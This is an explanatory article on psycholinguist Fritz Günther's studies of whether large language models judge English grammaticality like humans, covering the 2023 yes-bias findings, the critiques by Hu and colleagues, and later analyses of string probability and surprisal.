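# Fritz Günther on testing large language models' grammaticality judgments against human language competence

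## Who is Fritz Günther, and why ask a language model whether a sentence is grammatical?

Fritz Günther is a psycholinguist at Humboldt University Berlin who builds computer models of how people represent the meanings of words. In 2023 he and two linguists, Vittoria Dentella and Evelina Leivada, published a study in which they asked three large language models (LLMs) whether English sentences were grammatically correct. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, and its developers usually train it further to follow instructions. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) reported that the models often answered wrongly, changed their answers when a sentence was repeated, and tended to answer "yes". The paper set off a dispute over how researchers should test LLMs and whether LLMs have much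 to do with human language.

Günther studied psychology at Tübingen with a minor in mathematics, took his doctorate there, and then spent two years at the University of Milano-Bicocca. In December 2021 he came to Berlin to lead a junior research group under the Emmy Noether programme, through which the German Research Foundation lets early-career scientists run their own groups. Since October 2025 he has been on leave from that post as a guest professor of psychological methods in the same department, according to his Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin staff page, *Dr. Fritz Günther*. In its project, "What's in a name?", the group studied why speakers choose the names they do and what those names suggest to others. For example, German speakers call a mobile phone a "Handy", although "Mobiltelefon" would be the obvious word.

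### From word vectors to language models

Much of this work rests on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meanings. They assume that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. *Vector-space models of semantic representation from a cognitive perspective* (Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli, 2019) uses the pop lyric "never gonna give you up, never gonna let you down" as an example. "Never", "gonna" and "you" each occur twice alongside "give", while "up", "down" and "let" each occur once, so the vector for "give" is (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1).

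Such a model can place two words close together in meaning even if they never occur together. In another toy example from the same paper, "physician" occurs 4 times with "patient", 5 times with "hospital" and 3 times with "medicine"; for "doctor" the counts are 10, 10 and 7. "Physician" and "doctor" never occur together, but their vectors point in almost the same direction (their cosine is .995, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction), so the model treats them as close in meaning. Later systems such as word2vec get their vectors by training a small neural network to predict a word's neighbours, which is somewhat similar to what an LLM does.

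The 2019 paper defends these models against some psychologists who had dismissed them as engineering tools or mere language statistics. Günther and his co-authors replied that a model counts as a psychological theory because of what it is meant to explain, and that experiments then have to show whether it is a good one. They proposed two criteria for a general model of semantic memory, the store of word and world knowledge. It must predict human behaviour across many tasks, including tasks it was not designed for. It should also perform about as well as people do, neither failing where they succeed nor vastly outdoing them. The 2023 study does not cite this paper and concerns grammar rather than word meaning, but it holds LLMs to much the same standard.

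Günther has continued to work with LLMs since. His publications include a 2024 work that uses language models to capture how people define invented words, and a 2026 encyclopedia chapter, with Cassani, on LLMs in psycholinguistic studies. One of his current projects aims to reduce the work needed to test LLMs. New models and benchmarks appear all the time, and running every model on every benchmark would take an immense effort. The project uses item response theory, a method from psychological testing. It uses the answers of a first sample of test-takers to estimate how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A computer can then pick the most informative next question for each new model and stop once its estimate of the model's ability is precise enough.

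According to the 2023 paper, the linguists Dentella, of the Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona, and Leivada, of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, designed the research. Dentella carried it out, Günther analysed the data, and all three wrote the text.

### Probability, grammaticality and acceptability

During training, an LLM computes a probability for each possible next word in a text, and the training procedure compares this forecast with the word that really came next. It then adjusts the network's parameters so that the error shrinks. (The units are often pieces of words, which engineers call tokens.) A finished model therefore yields a probability for any next word in any context, and the product of these gives the probability of a whole string:

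P(The moon emerges) = P(The) × P(moon | The) × P(emerges | The moon)

Suppose the three factors are 1/8, 1/64 and 1/32. The string probability is then 1/16,384. Because such numbers soon become unwieldy, researchers mostly work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability. With logarithms to base 2, the three words have surprisals of 3, 6 and 5 bits, which add up to 14 for the string. The less expected a string is, the higher its surprisal. Researchers read surprisal directly from the model. Dentella and colleagues used the alternative, prompting, in which the researcher asks the model a question in words and scores the written answer.

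A string can be probable without being grammatical. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with eight strings made by combining "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". Linguists mark the other five with an asterisk, as in "*The moon emerge". GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, assigned the grammatical strings lower surprisal on average, but it assigned "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal, and so a lower probability, than "*The moon emerge". People have more reason to write about one moon than about several, and a string's probability depends on its content as well as its form.

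For this reason, researchers who work with probabilities usually compare minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in a single feature, such as "The moon emerges" and "*The moon emerge". The two sentences have nearly the same length, vocabulary and intended meaning, so most of the difference in probability should come from the grammar. Noam Chomsky illustrated the underlying problem in 1957 with a now classic example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The sentence was highly improbable when he coined it, but English speakers recognise it as grammatical and reject the same words in reverse order.

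Grammaticality also differs from acceptability, which is how good a sentence seems to a speaker. In simple cases the two match. "I ate an apple" obeys the rules of English and sounds fine, while "*I eated an apple" breaks them and sounds wrong. Leivada and Westergaard (2020), in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*, collected examples where grammaticality and acceptability differ, often because a sentence overloads the reader. "The cake that the baker who the hotel had hired made was stolen" is clumsy, and many readers would reject it, but it breaks no rule. Without "made", the sentence lacks a verb it needs, yet it may well seem better. The 2023 study included longer sentences of this type, classified strictly by rule, however easy or hard they were to read.

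Linguists describe the gap with Chomsky's terms competence and performance. Competence is what a speaker knows of the language, while performance is what the speaker does on a given occasion, with slips, fatigue and a limited memory. Someone who gets lost in the sentence about the cake may still know the rule. Müller (2025) argues in *Large Language Models* that usage-based construction grammar, which derives grammar from patterns of use, is wrong to reject this distinction. Without some such distinction, every slip by a tired participant would count as evidence about the grammar.

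### Why linguists trust speakers' judgments

A collection of texts contains only what people happened to write, so a sentence missing from it may be ungrammatical or just rare. Speakers can tell the difference when asked, which is why their judgments are central to the study of grammar. But these judgments are reports of how a sentence strikes someone, so linguists have to infer the grammar from them and allow for everything else that affects the impression.

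Critics have often questioned the reliability of this evidence, particularly when a single linguist supplies the judgment. Researchers have since checked published judgments in larger experiments. For example, Sprouse and Almeida (2012), in *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, examined those in the textbook *Core Syntax*. Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, conclude from the large replication studies that most published English judgments are robust, but they worry that judgments in other languages may be less so. They also think it pointless to retest uncontroversial facts, such as that "*the bear snuffleds" is bad English. Such examples raise the success rate of a random sample without settling any disputed case.

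This is a good record for a study of English sentences. Dentella and colleagues rely on it, and argue that careful experimenters can get usable judgments even from speakers of non-standard varieties or people with little schooling, provided that they ask participants to go by their own usage and ignore what school taught them. Much of the replication work, though, tests whether a contrast between sentences reappears across a group of people, not the narrower question of whether one person gives the same sentence the same answer ten times. The 2023 study needed its own human data on repeated answers, and collected them from 80 native speakers.

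### The claim under test

The models' answers matter to linguistics because some researchers hold that LLMs can serve as theories of human language. The best-known defender of this view is Steven Piantadosi of UC Berkeley, who circulated his argument in 2023 and published it in 2024 as *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. There he argues that the models "implement genuine theories of language" and that their success undermines strong claims that grammar is innate.

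It is not obvious how a heap of numerical parameters could be a theory, and Piantadosi explains it with an example from physics. Imagine a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. The physicist writes down an equation that contains both possibilities:

F(r, α) = α · 1/r + (1 − α) · 1/r²

Then the physicist fits α to measurements. A value near 1 supports the first law and a value near 0 supports the second, so fitting the parameter *is* comparing the theories. On this view, training an LLM is the same procedure with billions of parameters, a vast space of possible theories, and text as the data used to choose between them. The resulting theory is hard to read from the trained model, but Piantadosi insists that the model contains it.

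Piantadosi's evidence is mostly what the models can do. They learned by predicting text, with no grammar rules built in, yet they produce well-formed sentences with embedded clauses and correct agreement. A variant of GPT-2 scored nearly 90 per cent on SyntaxGym, a standard set of grammatical tests. He concedes that researchers do not deeply understand the models' internal representations, and that the models learn from at least a few thousand times as much language as a child does.

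Ambridge and Blything went further in 2024, writing that "large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics", a claim Müller quotes and disputes. Katzir, in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, rejects Piantadosi's claim altogether. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) takes a middle position, crediting the models with real knowledge of linguistic structure without rejecting linguists' older ideas about it.

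Dentella and colleagues approach the claim by considering what it means to have learned a rule. Someone who has learned a rule applies it wherever it holds and notices violations. Adult English speakers say "I ate an apple" and reject "*I eated an apple" because they have acquired both the rule for the past tense and its exceptions. If an LLM has learned the rules as people have, its judgments should be correct and should not change when a sentence is repeated, so it should answer "yes" all ten times it is asked about "I ate an apple". If its judgments are inaccurate or unstable, they argue, the belief that LLMs have human-like competence needs reconsidering, and the models' value as theories of language becomes doubtful.

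Accuracy and stability have to be measured together. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time might be following a mistaken rule, whereas answers that change suggest it has no rule. But stability alone doesn't show knowledge of grammar, since a program that always prints "yes" is stable too. That program would also be right about every grammatical sentence, so the ungrammatical ones provide most of the evidence.

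The authors expect LLMs' judgments to be at least as stable as people's, and possibly more so. People get tired or distracted, and sometimes their judgments are shaped by the identity they want to project. LLMs don't get tired and have no social identity to protect. The authors therefore speak of acceptability judgments in humans and grammaticality judgments in LLMs, and they see no excuse for inconsistent judgments from an LLM.

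This step is open to doubt. LLMs do not tire, but they commonly pick each word at random according to the probabilities they assign. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 80 per cent will answer "no" about two times in ten, even though what it has learned has not changed. Dentella and colleagues acknowledge that LLMs may be non-deterministic by design, but argue that the randomness should affect only how an answer is phrased, never whether it is true. That is a reasonable requirement for a reliable assistant, but a less convincing test of grammatical knowledge, because linguists do not treat every inconsistent human answer as a gap in competence.

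The argument also assumes that a model that knows the grammar can answer a question about it. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training texts never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned the structure of English as well as any other model and still be unable to answer. Dentella and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They wrote that if defenders of the models may dismiss any test that works for humans as unsuitable for LLMs, no result could ever count against the claim that LLMs have human-like language.

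## What did the models answer when asked, and did larger models do better?

Dentella and colleagues asked every model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?", followed by one of 80 sentences. The sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. Every sentence was presented ten times in a random order, so each model gave 800 answers. The team tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 (davinci-002 for short) in November 2022, text-davinci-003 in January 2023 and ChatGPT in February 2023. OpenAI had trained davinci-002 further on good sample answers. For the other two it added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer.

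Some of the phenomena are fairly simple, such as the order of adjectives, or the agreement of a verb with its subject when another noun stands in between. Others come from research on sentences that fool human readers. The centre-embedded sentences are probably the hardest. Slightly shortened, one of the ungrammatical ones is "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen later". Like the sentence about the cake without "made", it lacks a verb, in this case the athlete's. Put "won" after "hired" and the sentence is grammatical, though hardly easier to read. Three other phenomena set similar traps:

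| Phenomenon | Ungrammatical example (some shortened) | What is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anaphora | The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves | "Themselves" has to refer to the foreman, who is one person |
| Comparatives | Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did | "More couples" needs a second group, and Sandra's sister is not a group |
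| Negative polarity | The lawyers that no businessmen respected have ever received criticism | "Ever" needs a negative in the main clause, and "no" is inside the relative clause |

### Mostly "yes"

The models answered 57.2 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The three models did not differ reliably in accuracy, but they differed greatly in how often they answered "yes". Because exactly half the sentences were grammatical, a model's overall accuracy and its share of "yes" answers together determine how well it did on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

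For davinci-003, let g be the share of grammatical sentences it accepted and u the share of ungrammatical ones. It answered "yes" 89.1 per cent of the time, so (g + u)/2 = 0.891. A correct answer is a "yes" to a grammatical sentence or a "no" to an ungrammatical one, and 55.6 per cent of its answers were correct, so (g + 1 − u)/2 = 0.556. Hence g + u = 1.782 and g − u = 0.112, which gives g = 0.947 and u = 0.835. The model was right about nearly 95 per cent of the grammatical sentences and only 16.5 per cent of the ungrammatical ones. The same sum for the other two fills in the last columns here:

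| Model | Correct overall | "Yes" answers | Correct on grammatical | Correct on ungrammatical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 49.0% |
| davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 94.7% | 16.5% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82.0% | 32.0% |

The newer model, davinci-003, was no better at judging grammar than davinci-002. It answered "yes" more often, which made it more accurate on the grammatical sentences and less accurate on the ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models are not sensitive to the violations. This is a little too strong, since every model accepted grammatical sentences more often than ungrammatical ones, by 11 to 18 percentage points. The team also computed d′, which measures how well the models told the two kinds of sentence apart, regardless of any general leaning towards one answer. Zero would mean they could not tell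 them apart, and the models scored 0.63, which is weak but above zero.

Verb agreement was the only phenomenon in which the models beat chance on ungrammatical sentences. With centre embedding, they were at chance even on grammatical sentences, where a tendency to answer "yes" should have helped. According to the authors, the models succeed when neighbouring words indicate the answer and fail when it depends on the structure of the sentence. That explanation fits these two cases, but people find centre embedding hard too.

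### How often the answers changed

The team measured instability in two ways. An oscillation is a change from one presentation of a sentence to the next, so ten presentations allow at most nine. Deviations count the less frequent answer over all ten presentations, so there can be at most five. The paper illustrates the difference with four sequences (Y for "yes", N for "no"):

| Ten answers to one sentence | Oscillations | Deviations |
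| --- | --- | --- |
| YYYYYYYYYN | 1 | 1 |
| YYYYNYYYYY | 2 | 1 |
| YYYYYNNNNN | 1 | 5 |
| YNYNYNYNYN | 9 | 5 |

The third sequence looks like a change of answer and the fourth like the output of a model with no stable answer, yet both have the same number of deviations. Across the three models, the estimated chance of an oscillation was between 18 and 26 per cent, and on average 1.84 of the ten answers deviated. For ungrammatical sentences, one answer from davinci-002 did not predict the next. The most consistent model was davinci-003, most likely because it nearly always answered "yes".

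Random sampling could produce much of this inconsistency. If a model accepts a sentence with a fixed probability p, two successive answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). When p is 0.88, this is 21 per cent, well inside the observed range.

Sampling does not explain the errors, however. If the models favoured the correct answer and erred only by chance, their more frequent answer to each sentence should mostly be correct. Dentella and colleagues checked this by discarding all answers that deviated from the more frequent one. Accuracy on grammatical sentences rose, to 100 per cent for davinci-003, but accuracy on ungrammatical ones fell. The share of "yes" answers rose from 74.7 to 85.0 per cent, which shows that the occasional "no" had been hiding part of the bias.

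### The human comparison

The team recruited its 80 native speakers online. Ten people judged each phenomenon, and each person judged only one. Participants saw each of their phenomenon's ten sentences ten times, along with a few attention checks such as "Red is new door the", and pressed C for correct or N for not correct. The team excluded 14 other people who failed a check. The median participant took about nine minutes.

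People and models did not differ reliably in accuracy or consistency on grammatical sentences, but people rejected ungrammatical sentences far more often and more consistently. People also became more accurate and consistent as the sentences were repeated. The models as a group did neither, though ChatGPT may have improved a little on ungrammatical sentences. This difference in improvement is less informative than the others, because a person can remember a sentence and reconsider it, while answering questions does not change a model's parameters. A model could improve only if the same conversation still included its earlier answers.

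### Objections to the test, and the replies

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) responded in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* by re-analysing the same sentences. Their main argument rests on the models' probabilities, which were higher for the grammatical version of nearly every sentence. They also criticised the questioning because people had to press one of two keys, whereas the models could answer freely and the researchers then coded those answers as right or wrong.

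So Hu's group asked the models again, this time telling them to reply with C or N, as the people had been told. The yes-response bias disappeared in every model except davinci-002. Both davinci models still scored near chance, and davinci-003 hardly improved after losing the bias, so the bias cannot have been their only problem. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the 2023 study had not included, now scored higher than people.

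The other complaint concerned the answer key. The 2023 study counted "themselves" as an error when it refers to one person, but plenty of English speakers use it that way. In the human data on anaphora, Hu and colleagues found one cluster of participants who followed the key and another who accepted everything. They also report that 43 per cent accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key marks as ungrammatical. They think these people simply speak a slightly different English, whereas Dentella and colleagues had put most human errors down to tiredness, distraction and the like. (The 2023 paper does allow for some variation. It concedes that sticklers might reject one of its grammatical sentences because it has "who" for "whom".)

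Hu's group is surely right about "themselves", though ten people per phenomenon are too few to show how common each usage is. The 43 per cent must be a share of answers, since 43 per cent of ten people is not a whole number. Even with a corrected answer key, davinci-003 would do badly. It wrongly accepted ungrammatical sentences about 334 times out of 400. If it accepted all ten of the disputed anaphora and adverb sentences every time, and those 100 answers are counted as correct, it still accepted 234 of the remaining 300, or 78 per cent.

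In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that their critics held people and models to different standards. They later went through the raw answers from the new test. One model had replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which Hu's group had counted as a correct C. Hu's group had also dropped a reply about a teacher's lesson on the Civil War because it contained neither letter. Günther and his co-authors argue that nobody would accept such answers from a human participant. If all such answers are counted as wrong, people again beat both davinci models. That changes little, because Hu's group had already found that those two performed near chance, and it does not overturn the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

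They made a different argument against the newer models. The test sentences were online and people were discussing them on social media before Hu's group ran its test, so the models might have been trained on them. This is possible, but nobody has shown that it happened.

### Why "yes"?

The 2023 paper offers two explanations for the bias and calls both speculation. The models might default to "yes" when the answer is unclear, or the bias might come from their training texts, which contain far more correct English than incorrect English. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the later test. If training on mostly correct sentences made a model judge everything correct, it should still do so when the answer is C instead of "yes", but davinci-003 did not.

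The form of the question seems to affect the answers. Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says, so they advise against yes/no questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested several models in English, German and Polish, and found that rephrasing a question as yes/no significantly changed the answers. This effect need not favour "yes", though. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) splits the bias into separate components in newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and some components are positive in one model and negative in another. Those were moral questions, so the figures don't carry over to grammar, but they make a single cause for all models look unlikely.

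Another possible cause is training on human feedback, since raters may prefer agreeable answers. The "yes" rate rose from 60 to 89 per cent between davinci-002 and davinci-003, when OpenAI added this training. But ChatGPT had it too and answered "yes" less often than davinci-003, and three models are too few to isolate the effect of one difference between them.

### GPT-4 against people

In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025) then tested whether larger models would come closer to human performance. They kept the 40 sentences on anaphora, centre embedding, comparatives and negative polarity, the four phenomena on which the earlier models had done worst. In September 2023 they put each sentence ten times to GPT-4 and to Google's Bard, and they reused the older answers from ChatGPT and from people.

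GPT-4 got 80.3 per cent right and people 76.1 per cent. It was the first model in this series to beat chance on ungrammatical sentences. Its score of 93.5 per cent on the grammatical sentences implies about 67 per cent on the ungrammatical ones. People still did better on those. The authors say GPT-4 does not show the yes-response bias, but their figures imply that it answered "yes" about 63 per cent of the time, so it still leaned towards "yes", though more mildly.

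GPT-4 also changed its answer more often than people did, in 12.5 per cent of cases against 9.6 per cent. Again the problem was ungrammatical sentences; on grammatical ones, GPT-4 changed its answer less often than people did. The overall difference is small, and GPT-4 and people did not differ reliably in deviations per sentence (1.03 against 0.81) or in accuracy when only the more frequent answer to each sentence was counted. The paper also says that GPT-4 got worse at ungrammatical sentences with repetition, but the reported test found no reliable change (p = .514).

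The paper compares GPT-4 with 80 humans "on the same stimuli", but GPT-4 was tested on only the four hard phenomena of the original eight. Each person had judged only one phenomenon, so the comparison should include just 40 people. All 80 seem to have been included, because the test on deviations has 766 degrees of freedom, which cannot exceed the number of data points. Forty people with ten sentences each, plus GPT-4's 40, make only 440 data points, whereas 80 people would make 840. If so, the human figure of 76.1 per cent covers all eight phenomena and GPT-4's covers only four. The comparison would then probably overstate how well people did relative to GPT-4, since by Hu's count they got just 47.1 per cent right on centre embedding.

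GPT-4, the largest model, did much better than Bard and ChatGPT, which did about equally well. Dentella and colleagues put Bard at 137 billion parameters, ChatGPT at 175 billion and GPT-4 at 1.5 trillion, although OpenAI published no figure when it released GPT-4. Size may not explain GPT-4's better performance, because the three models also differ in training data and methods, and Dentella and colleagues say that GPT-4 and Bard may have been exposed to the test sentences.

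### Newer models

All of these models are now old, and there appears to be no published test of a model from 2025 or 2026 on the original 80 sentences. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) comes close in that it takes its comparative illusions from the same earlier research as the 2023 study. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it wrote far more about the illusions than about similar sentences without them, though longer reasoning can still end in a wrong answer. People also read the illusions more slowly.

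In the broadest recent test, models chose between two sentences instead of answering yes or no. Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, gave five models 1,184 pairs of sentences based on examples from a linguistics journal, and asked 50 times per pair which sentence was more acceptable. People pick the one that linguists prefer about 93 per cent of the time, and most of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, did so more often. They were weakest on binding, the rules for what words like "himself" and "themselves" can refer to, which the anaphora sentences of 2023 also tested. A forced choice leaves no room for a yes-response bias, so these results can't show whether the bias has gone. Forced choice isn't necessarily easier, either. An earlier study with much the same material, *Grammaticality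 Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (2024), found that ChatGPT agreed with linguists on 73 to 95 per cent of the phenomena, depending on the task, and did worst on forced choice.

Results from tests with single sentences are more mixed. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4 rate sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4 separated good sentences from bad ones perfectly in two English constructions, including the "parasitic gap" of "Which report did you file without reading?", where one question word is the object of both verbs. On questions where the question word belongs to both halves of a coordination, such as "What did Mary buy and John sell?", it scored 83 per cent in English and only 29 per cent in Norwegian. *For GPT-4 as with Humans* (2025) examined questions and other constructions that move a phrase far from its verb. How acceptable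 people find these depends partly on which part of the sentence is background information, and GPT-4's judgments followed the same pattern.

Günther also co-wrote *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, 2025), which tested o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025. Given 16 sentences to assess, the model rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones but also three of the five grammatical ones, the opposite of a yes-response bias. Elsewhere in the study it made familiar errors, accepting "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb, and "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have".

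The authors stress that the sample was small and that they had no human data. The answer key is again open to dispute. The model was marked wrong for rejecting "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", among other sentences. Murphy and colleagues count it as grammatical because Saul could be the prize, perhaps a pet or a robot, but many speakers would reject it on first reading. Whether a model passes may also depend on whose judgment the researchers ask it for. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) reports that some reasoning models come close to the textbook verdicts when told to answer as an expert in generative syntax.

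## Do a model's probabilities reveal grammatical knowledge that its answers hide?

All of these tests ask the model a question in words. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued that such questions underestimate what models know, since a model may have learned the grammar without knowing what "grammatical" means. They recommend measuring the model's probabilities instead.

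In their 2024 letter, Hu and colleagues did this with the sentences of the 2023 study. They wrote a counterpart for each sentence to make a minimal pair, such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work" and "Gary perhaps still drives to work". Davinci-002 and davinci-003 assigned a probability to each sentence separately, and a model scored a point when the grammatical sentence had the higher probability.

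Both models had done little better than chance when asked, but now scored at or near 100 per cent on seven of the eight phenomena. The exception was centre embedding, where the human participants had also done badly.

The letter also compares the probabilities with people's answers. For every sentence that people had judged, Hu's group subtracted the surprisal of its counterpart from its own and compared the difference with the share of people who had accepted the sentence. The more surprising a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the fewer people tended to accept it. The correlation was −0.74 for davinci-002 and −0.67 for davinci-003, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. These are strong correlations, but half the sentences were grammatical and half were not, and both people's answers and the models' probabilities mostly separated the two groups. That alone would produce a strong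 correlation, even if the probabilities did not reflect which errors people find worse.

### One sentence at a time

Leivada and colleagues saw a double standard here too. People had judged one sentence at a time and were told to assess grammatical correctness, while the models only had to rank two sentences and were given no criterion. The researchers argued that if probability measures grammaticality, grammatical sentences should fall below some surprisal cut-off and ungrammatical ones above it.

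Günther and his co-authors tried every possible probability cut-off on the data from Hu's group. The best classified 60 per cent of sentences correctly for davinci-002 and 58 per cent for davinci-003, almost exactly what the models had scored when asked. They then repeated the analysis on 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, using the 2023 sentences and BLiMP, a standard collection of about 67,000 English minimal pairs. The best cut-offs classified 55 to 61 per cent of sentences correctly. If anything, these figures overstate how well the cut-offs work, because the researchers chose each one using the correct answers.

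Sentence length explains some of the failure. The analysis used each sentence's total surprisal, which grows with every word, so a long grammatical sentence can easily have a higher total than a short ungrammatical one. In later tests, correcting for length helped only somewhat.

Leivada, Dentella and Günther went further in their reply, arguing that a model that needs a comparison to tell good sentences from bad already differs from people, who need none. This misdescribes the test, because the model processes each sentence separately. The researcher needs the second sentence to cancel out everything else that affects the probability. Still, they are right that nobody can tell from a single sentence's probability whether it is grammatical.

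### The message and the grammar

In the paper on string probability, which came out as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal in 2026, Hu and colleagues accept that no such cut-off exists and explain why. They treat a string as the product of two things: the message someone wants to express, and whether the person expresses it grammatically. To get the probability of a string, take each possible message and multiply three numbers: the probability of the message, the probability that the speaker gets the grammar right (or wrong), and the probability that the outcome is this particular string. Then add up the results:

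P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here s is the string, m is the message, and g is 1 if the speaker follows the grammar and 0 if there is an error. The sum runs over all messages and both values of g. To keep the mathematics simple, Hu's group assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as different messages.

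If errors are rare, nearly all of the sum comes from the term for m, the message the speaker most likely intended. Let ε be the probability of an error and K the number of different errors a speaker could make at that point. Then a grammatical string has a probability of about (1 − ε) × P(m), and a string with one error has a probability of about (ε/K) × P(m).

Their example of the moon emerging illustrates the consequence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that speakers make an error in one of every 100 sentences, and that there are three equally likely errors, one for each word. Suppose also that one utterance in a thousand is about the moon emerging, and one in a million is about several moons emerging.

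| String | Calculation | Probability, per million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The moon emerges | 0.99 × 1/1,000 | 990 |
| *The moon emerge | 0.01/3 × 1/1,000 | 3.3 |
| The moons emerge | 0.99 × 1/1,000,000 | 0.99 |

The first two strings share a message, so the message's probability cancels out when they are compared, and the grammatical one is about 300 times as probable. The third is less probable than the second because its message is much rarer. GPT-2 also ranks the third below the second.

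The example also shows that two sentences can differ by one word and still not be a fair test of grammar. Hu's group list "The moons emerge" and "*The moon emerge" among the seven minimal pairs in their toy set. The two sentences don't meet the group's own definition of a minimal pair, because the most likely message behind "*The moon emerge" is about one moon. A model that prefers the ungrammatical sentence here has therefore not made a mistake about grammar.

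With these numbers, a grammatical sentence is about 300 times as probable as an ungrammatical one when their messages are equally probable. The ungrammatical sentence will be more probable if its message is more than about 300 times as probable as the other's, and such differences are common among unrelated sentences. So the account predicts that probability will do a poor job of separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they are unpaired. Futrell (2026) makes the same point in lecture slides, saying that there is no global probability threshold for grammaticality and that probability theory gives no reason to expect one.

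To test this, Hu and colleagues ran GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a much larger open model from Meta, on five English datasets. On minimal pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80 per cent of the time. For unpaired sentences, the team measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random grammatical sentence from the pool scores higher than a random ungrammatical one. An uninformative score gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

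The AUC never exceeded 0.75, even when the scores corrected for other influences on probability. The best corrections were averaging over the words and subtracting each word's general frequency before averaging.

Accuracy on pairs and AUC both measure how often a model ranks a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one. They differ only in whether the ungrammatical sentence is the grammatical one's match or is chosen at random. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports both for the same BLiMP sentences, using average log probability. Llama-3.1-8B ranked 78 per cent of the pairs correctly, but its AUC was only about 0.60, so it lost most of its advantage over chance when the matching sentence was replaced with a random one.

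A model that knew no grammar would also separate the sentences badly, so poor separation does not by itself favour the account of Hu's group. Two other predictions are more informative. If a sentence's probability depends mostly on its message, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated, and they were across some 280,000 English and Chinese pairs. The difference in log probability within a pair should also correlate with the difference in people's ratings, because the shared message cancels out and leaves the effect of the error. It did in both languages. This is better evidence than the correlations in the 2024 letter, because every pair contained a better and a worse sentence, so that division could not have produced the correlation. But the account also implies that the correlation should weaken as the two sentences differ more in meaning, and the correlation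 with ratings did so only in English.

The paper's appendix also predicts that better models should separate unpaired sentences better, because they should make fewer errors and concentrate on plausible messages. This prediction has little support so far. In the figures from Wang and colleagues, Google's Gemma-2 has the same AUC on BLiMP, 0.58, with 2 billion parameters as with 9 billion. The larger version was no better on pairs either, so it may not be a better model in the relevant sense.

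### Cold water and cold laptops

Günther and seven co-authors then tested whether sentences can get a low probability for reasons other than bad grammar. Earlier studies had mostly compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, so grammar was the only thing that could go wrong. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, compare this to judging the salt in a dish from the diner's face. Too much salt produces disgust, but so does too much oregano. An experiment that varies only the salt will find that disgust matches the salt perfectly, and will miss its other causes.

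The team took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending of each in four ways. They measured how much each change raised the surprisal in eight open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| New ending | What changed | Predicted rise | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cold beer | A less frequent phrase | Smallest | No reliable rise in any model |
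| cold tears | Drinkable, but an odd thing to crave | Small | Same as "water cold" in seven models, higher in one |
| cold laptops | Nobody can drink a laptop | Medium | Higher than "water cold" in all eight |
| water cold | Ungrammatical word order | Largest | A clear rise in every model |

The team reasoned that if surprisal indicates ungrammaticality, the ungrammatical endings should stand out. Instead, the surprisal values of the three kinds of deviant sentence overlapped heavily, and the semantically odd sentences had the highest on average. Using the paper's formula, which measures surprisal in bits, "laptops" endings exceeded ungrammatical ones by 2.3 to 4.7 bits, depending on the model. This makes them roughly 5 to 27 times less probable relative to the original. Differences in noun frequency did not explain the result.

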